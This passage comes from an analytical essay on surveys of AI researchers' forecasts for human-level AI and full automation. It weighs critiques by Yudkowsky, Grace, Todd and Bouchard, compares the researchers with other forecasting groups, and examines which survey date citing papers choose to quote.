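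Yudkowsky supports this with a story from a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named a robot that puts away dishes without breaking them, and the other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense in reading. The best systems were then scoring 50% or 60% on that test. A few months later a new result reached about 70%, so the second prediction nearly failed. Yudkowsky's main point is that the panel only began to think about actual progress when he asked for something specific.

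The survey data are consistent with respondents having no settled view on the timing of HLMI. Respondents had a few minutes to answer, most had given the timing limited thought, and their dates changed with the format of the question.

But "no models" is too strong. The 2016 forecasts for narrow tasks did better than the same forecasts shuffled at random, so respondents knew something about what was hard. The gap that Yudkowsky quotes also has possible explanations other than empty answers. For instance, people who had just given a date for the hardest job they could think of may have hurriedly chosen a later one for "all occupations" to stay consistent.

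Yudkowsky also cites mistaken forecasts from history. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was impossible with uranium, three years before he oversaw the first one. These cases are striking, but Yudkowsky picked them from inventions that did arrive soon, leaving out experts who said "fifty years" and then waited a century. He partly concedes this, noting that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. He objects to forecasters' confidence, because not seeing how to do something feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two.

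A reader who accepts the argument can't use 121 years as a reason to relax or 44 years as a reason to hurry. Yudkowsky thinks almost nobody can predict the timing of such developments more than a year or two ahead. That view implies a very wide range of dates rather than an early date.

### Weak evidence that still counts

The people who run the survey share much of the critics' skepticism. In a 2018 interview, *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn’t a great guide* (Wiblin and Harris), Grace considered the researchers' guesses "only weak evidence". She has also said that the first wave pretty much showed that researchers' expectations aren't a decent guide to what will happen, and that people should give them a lot less weight. Grace and colleagues are slightly more positive in their 2025 paper. They deny that the forecasts are a reliable guide to the truth but call them "one important piece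 of the puzzle", since researchers know the technology and how it has developed so far.

This position is hard to dispute, partly because it is vague. A source given 30% weight could be described as both weak evidence and an important piece of the puzzle, and so could a source given 10%.

The early presentation was also arguably less cautious than Grace was. The abstract of the 2017 paper listed the dates for tasks and for jobs as two things researchers believe, without mentioning that they conflict. A quick reader would have seen two findings and missed the reason to doubt both. The 2025 paper has a subsection on the gap.

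In *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025), written for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd is sceptical of the researchers' specific numbers. They gave conflicting answers, some of their forecasts have already failed, and publishing papers on one kind of algorithm doesn't make someone good at judging the whole field. But he accepts the weaker finding that, as of 2023, a significant fraction of researchers thought something like AGI was a realistic near-term possibility. He argues that if 30% of experts say your plane will explode and 70% say it won't, you shouldn't treat their disagreement as a reason to board.

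This fraction also depends on the wording, as the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulated show. Among respondents who gave probabilities, at least half put the chance of HLMI within 10 years at 10% or more, and at least 15% did so for full automation. Among those who named years, more than half put a 10% chance of HLMI within 10 years, and at least 15% did so for full automation. So Todd's finding holds under all four versions of the question, although "a significant fraction" might mean one researcher in seven or well over half.

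It is less clear whether that is enough for the plane analogy, because passengers assume that the engineers who predict an explosion have inspected the plane. Many of these respondents spent a couple of minutes on the question, and an answer of 10% may have meant that they didn't know. Still, an engineer who doesn't know whether a plane will explode gives passengers little reassurance.

Todd sets the researchers beside four other groups. One of them, Samotsvety, is a team of forecasters with a very good record and a strong interest in AI. The groups used different definitions of AGI, so the dates are only roughly comparable:

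| Group | When asked | Date for a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | January 2025 | 2026 |
| Metaculus forecasters | January 2025 | 2027 |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | About 2029 |
| AI researchers (HLMI) | 2023 | About 2032 |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2022 | 2047 |

By February 2026 the Metaculus date had moved back to 2029. Most of these groups expected AGI sooner than the researchers did, so discounting the researchers and spreading the weight over company leaders, Metaculus and Samotsvety gives an earlier date. Only shifting the weight to the 2022 superforecasters gives a later one. They made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out, and Todd notes that their predictions about computing power have already proved wrong.

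### Distrusting every forecast

Yarrow Bouchard, who criticised LEAP's scenario question, would discount the whole table. In a post that set out both ESPAI dates and two sets of superforecasts, Bouchard called AGI forecasts unrigorous and "just guesses". After learning that a change of format and examples had moved the public's estimate of extinction risk by a factor of 750,000, Bouchard wondered whether to keep citing ESPAI at all. The 69-year gap between the ESPAI dates, which Bouchard had taken for a quirk of one survey, now seemed to be a problem with surveys in general.

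The best thing about this position is its even-handedness, since it doesn't reject the researchers in favour of another group whose answers nobody has tested. Bouchard also reasonably asks readers who accept guesses much earlier than those of researchers and superforecasters to explain why.

In place of the survey forecasts, Bouchard puts the chance of AGI before 2033 at well below 0.1%, while admitting that this is as unrigorous as anyone else's guess. But if nobody can forecast AGI, nobody can justify a probability that close to zero. Suppose someone reads the illustrative model's range as a forecast of the arrival date, with a midpoint of 47 years and a spread of 0.76. The chance of arrival within nine years of the 2023 survey, so by 2032, is then about 1.5%. Someone who trusts the survey half as much, and doubles the spread, gets about 14%. With the same midpoint, trusting the survey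 less makes both very early and very late dates more likely.

Bouchard separately argues that AGI would need advances in basic science that few people are working on, and that such advances usually take a long time to become working technology. If that is right, it could justify a low probability, but the case would then rest on a claim about science, which the inconsistency of surveys does not support.

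### Which date gets the discount

When a survey gives two dates, it is tempting to find fault only with the unwelcome one. Seven of the citing papers in Adamczewski's sample quoted at least one of the dates. All seven gave the date for HLMI, and only one also gave the date for full automation.

Seven papers are a small sample, but the imbalance is unlikely to be luck. If each of the six that gave a single date had been equally likely to give either one, the chance of all six giving the HLMI date would have been 1 in 64. The later date was also easy to find, because the abstract of the survey paper gives both in consecutive sentences.

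Some of them may have had good reasons. HLMI comes first in the paper, received more than twice as many answers and resembles the usual idea of AGI. Todd argues that "all tasks" is the more relevant milestone for predicting when AI might speed up research. Early dates are also more interesting, and Bouchard suspects that people repeat them for that reason. Three of the six papers have existential or catastrophic risk from AI in their titles, a subject that matters more if HLMI is close.

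The choice of milestone greatly affects how the researchers compare with other groups. In Todd's table they come fourth out of five, with a 25% chance by about 2032. Adamczewski's recalculation of the published curve for full automation doesn't reach even 20% until 2051, so using that milestone would put the researchers last, behind the superforecasters.

The date for full automation is less familiar than the date for HLMI, and people also seem to check it less. Todd's article says the researchers gave a 20% chance that all occupations would be automated by 2079, which is 28 years later than in the recalculated curve. The figure may describe the median respondent instead of the average, since the typical answer for full automation within 50 years was 10%, but readers can't tell from the article. A similar discrepancy in the HLMI date would probably have drawn complaints.

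There is no comparable evidence that sceptics quote 2116 and leave out 2047. Yudkowsky, Heninger and Bouchard all give both dates. But a sceptic can still favour a late date less openly, by using the gap between the two dates to dismiss 2047 and then relying on a private guess of "not this century". The gap doesn't support that guess any more than it supports 2047.

One way to test a reason for discounting a forecast is to imagine the results reversed, with 2116 for all tasks and 2047 for all occupations. Someone who now ignores the occupation date because jobs are just bundles of tasks would have to ignore 2047 and report 2116. Someone who now trusts the occupation date because respondents had thought about real jobs first would have to defend 2047. If either would switch arguments to keep the date they favor now, their reason is really a preference about when AGI should arrive. Hasty answers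 and sensitivity to format would count against both dates, as they do now.
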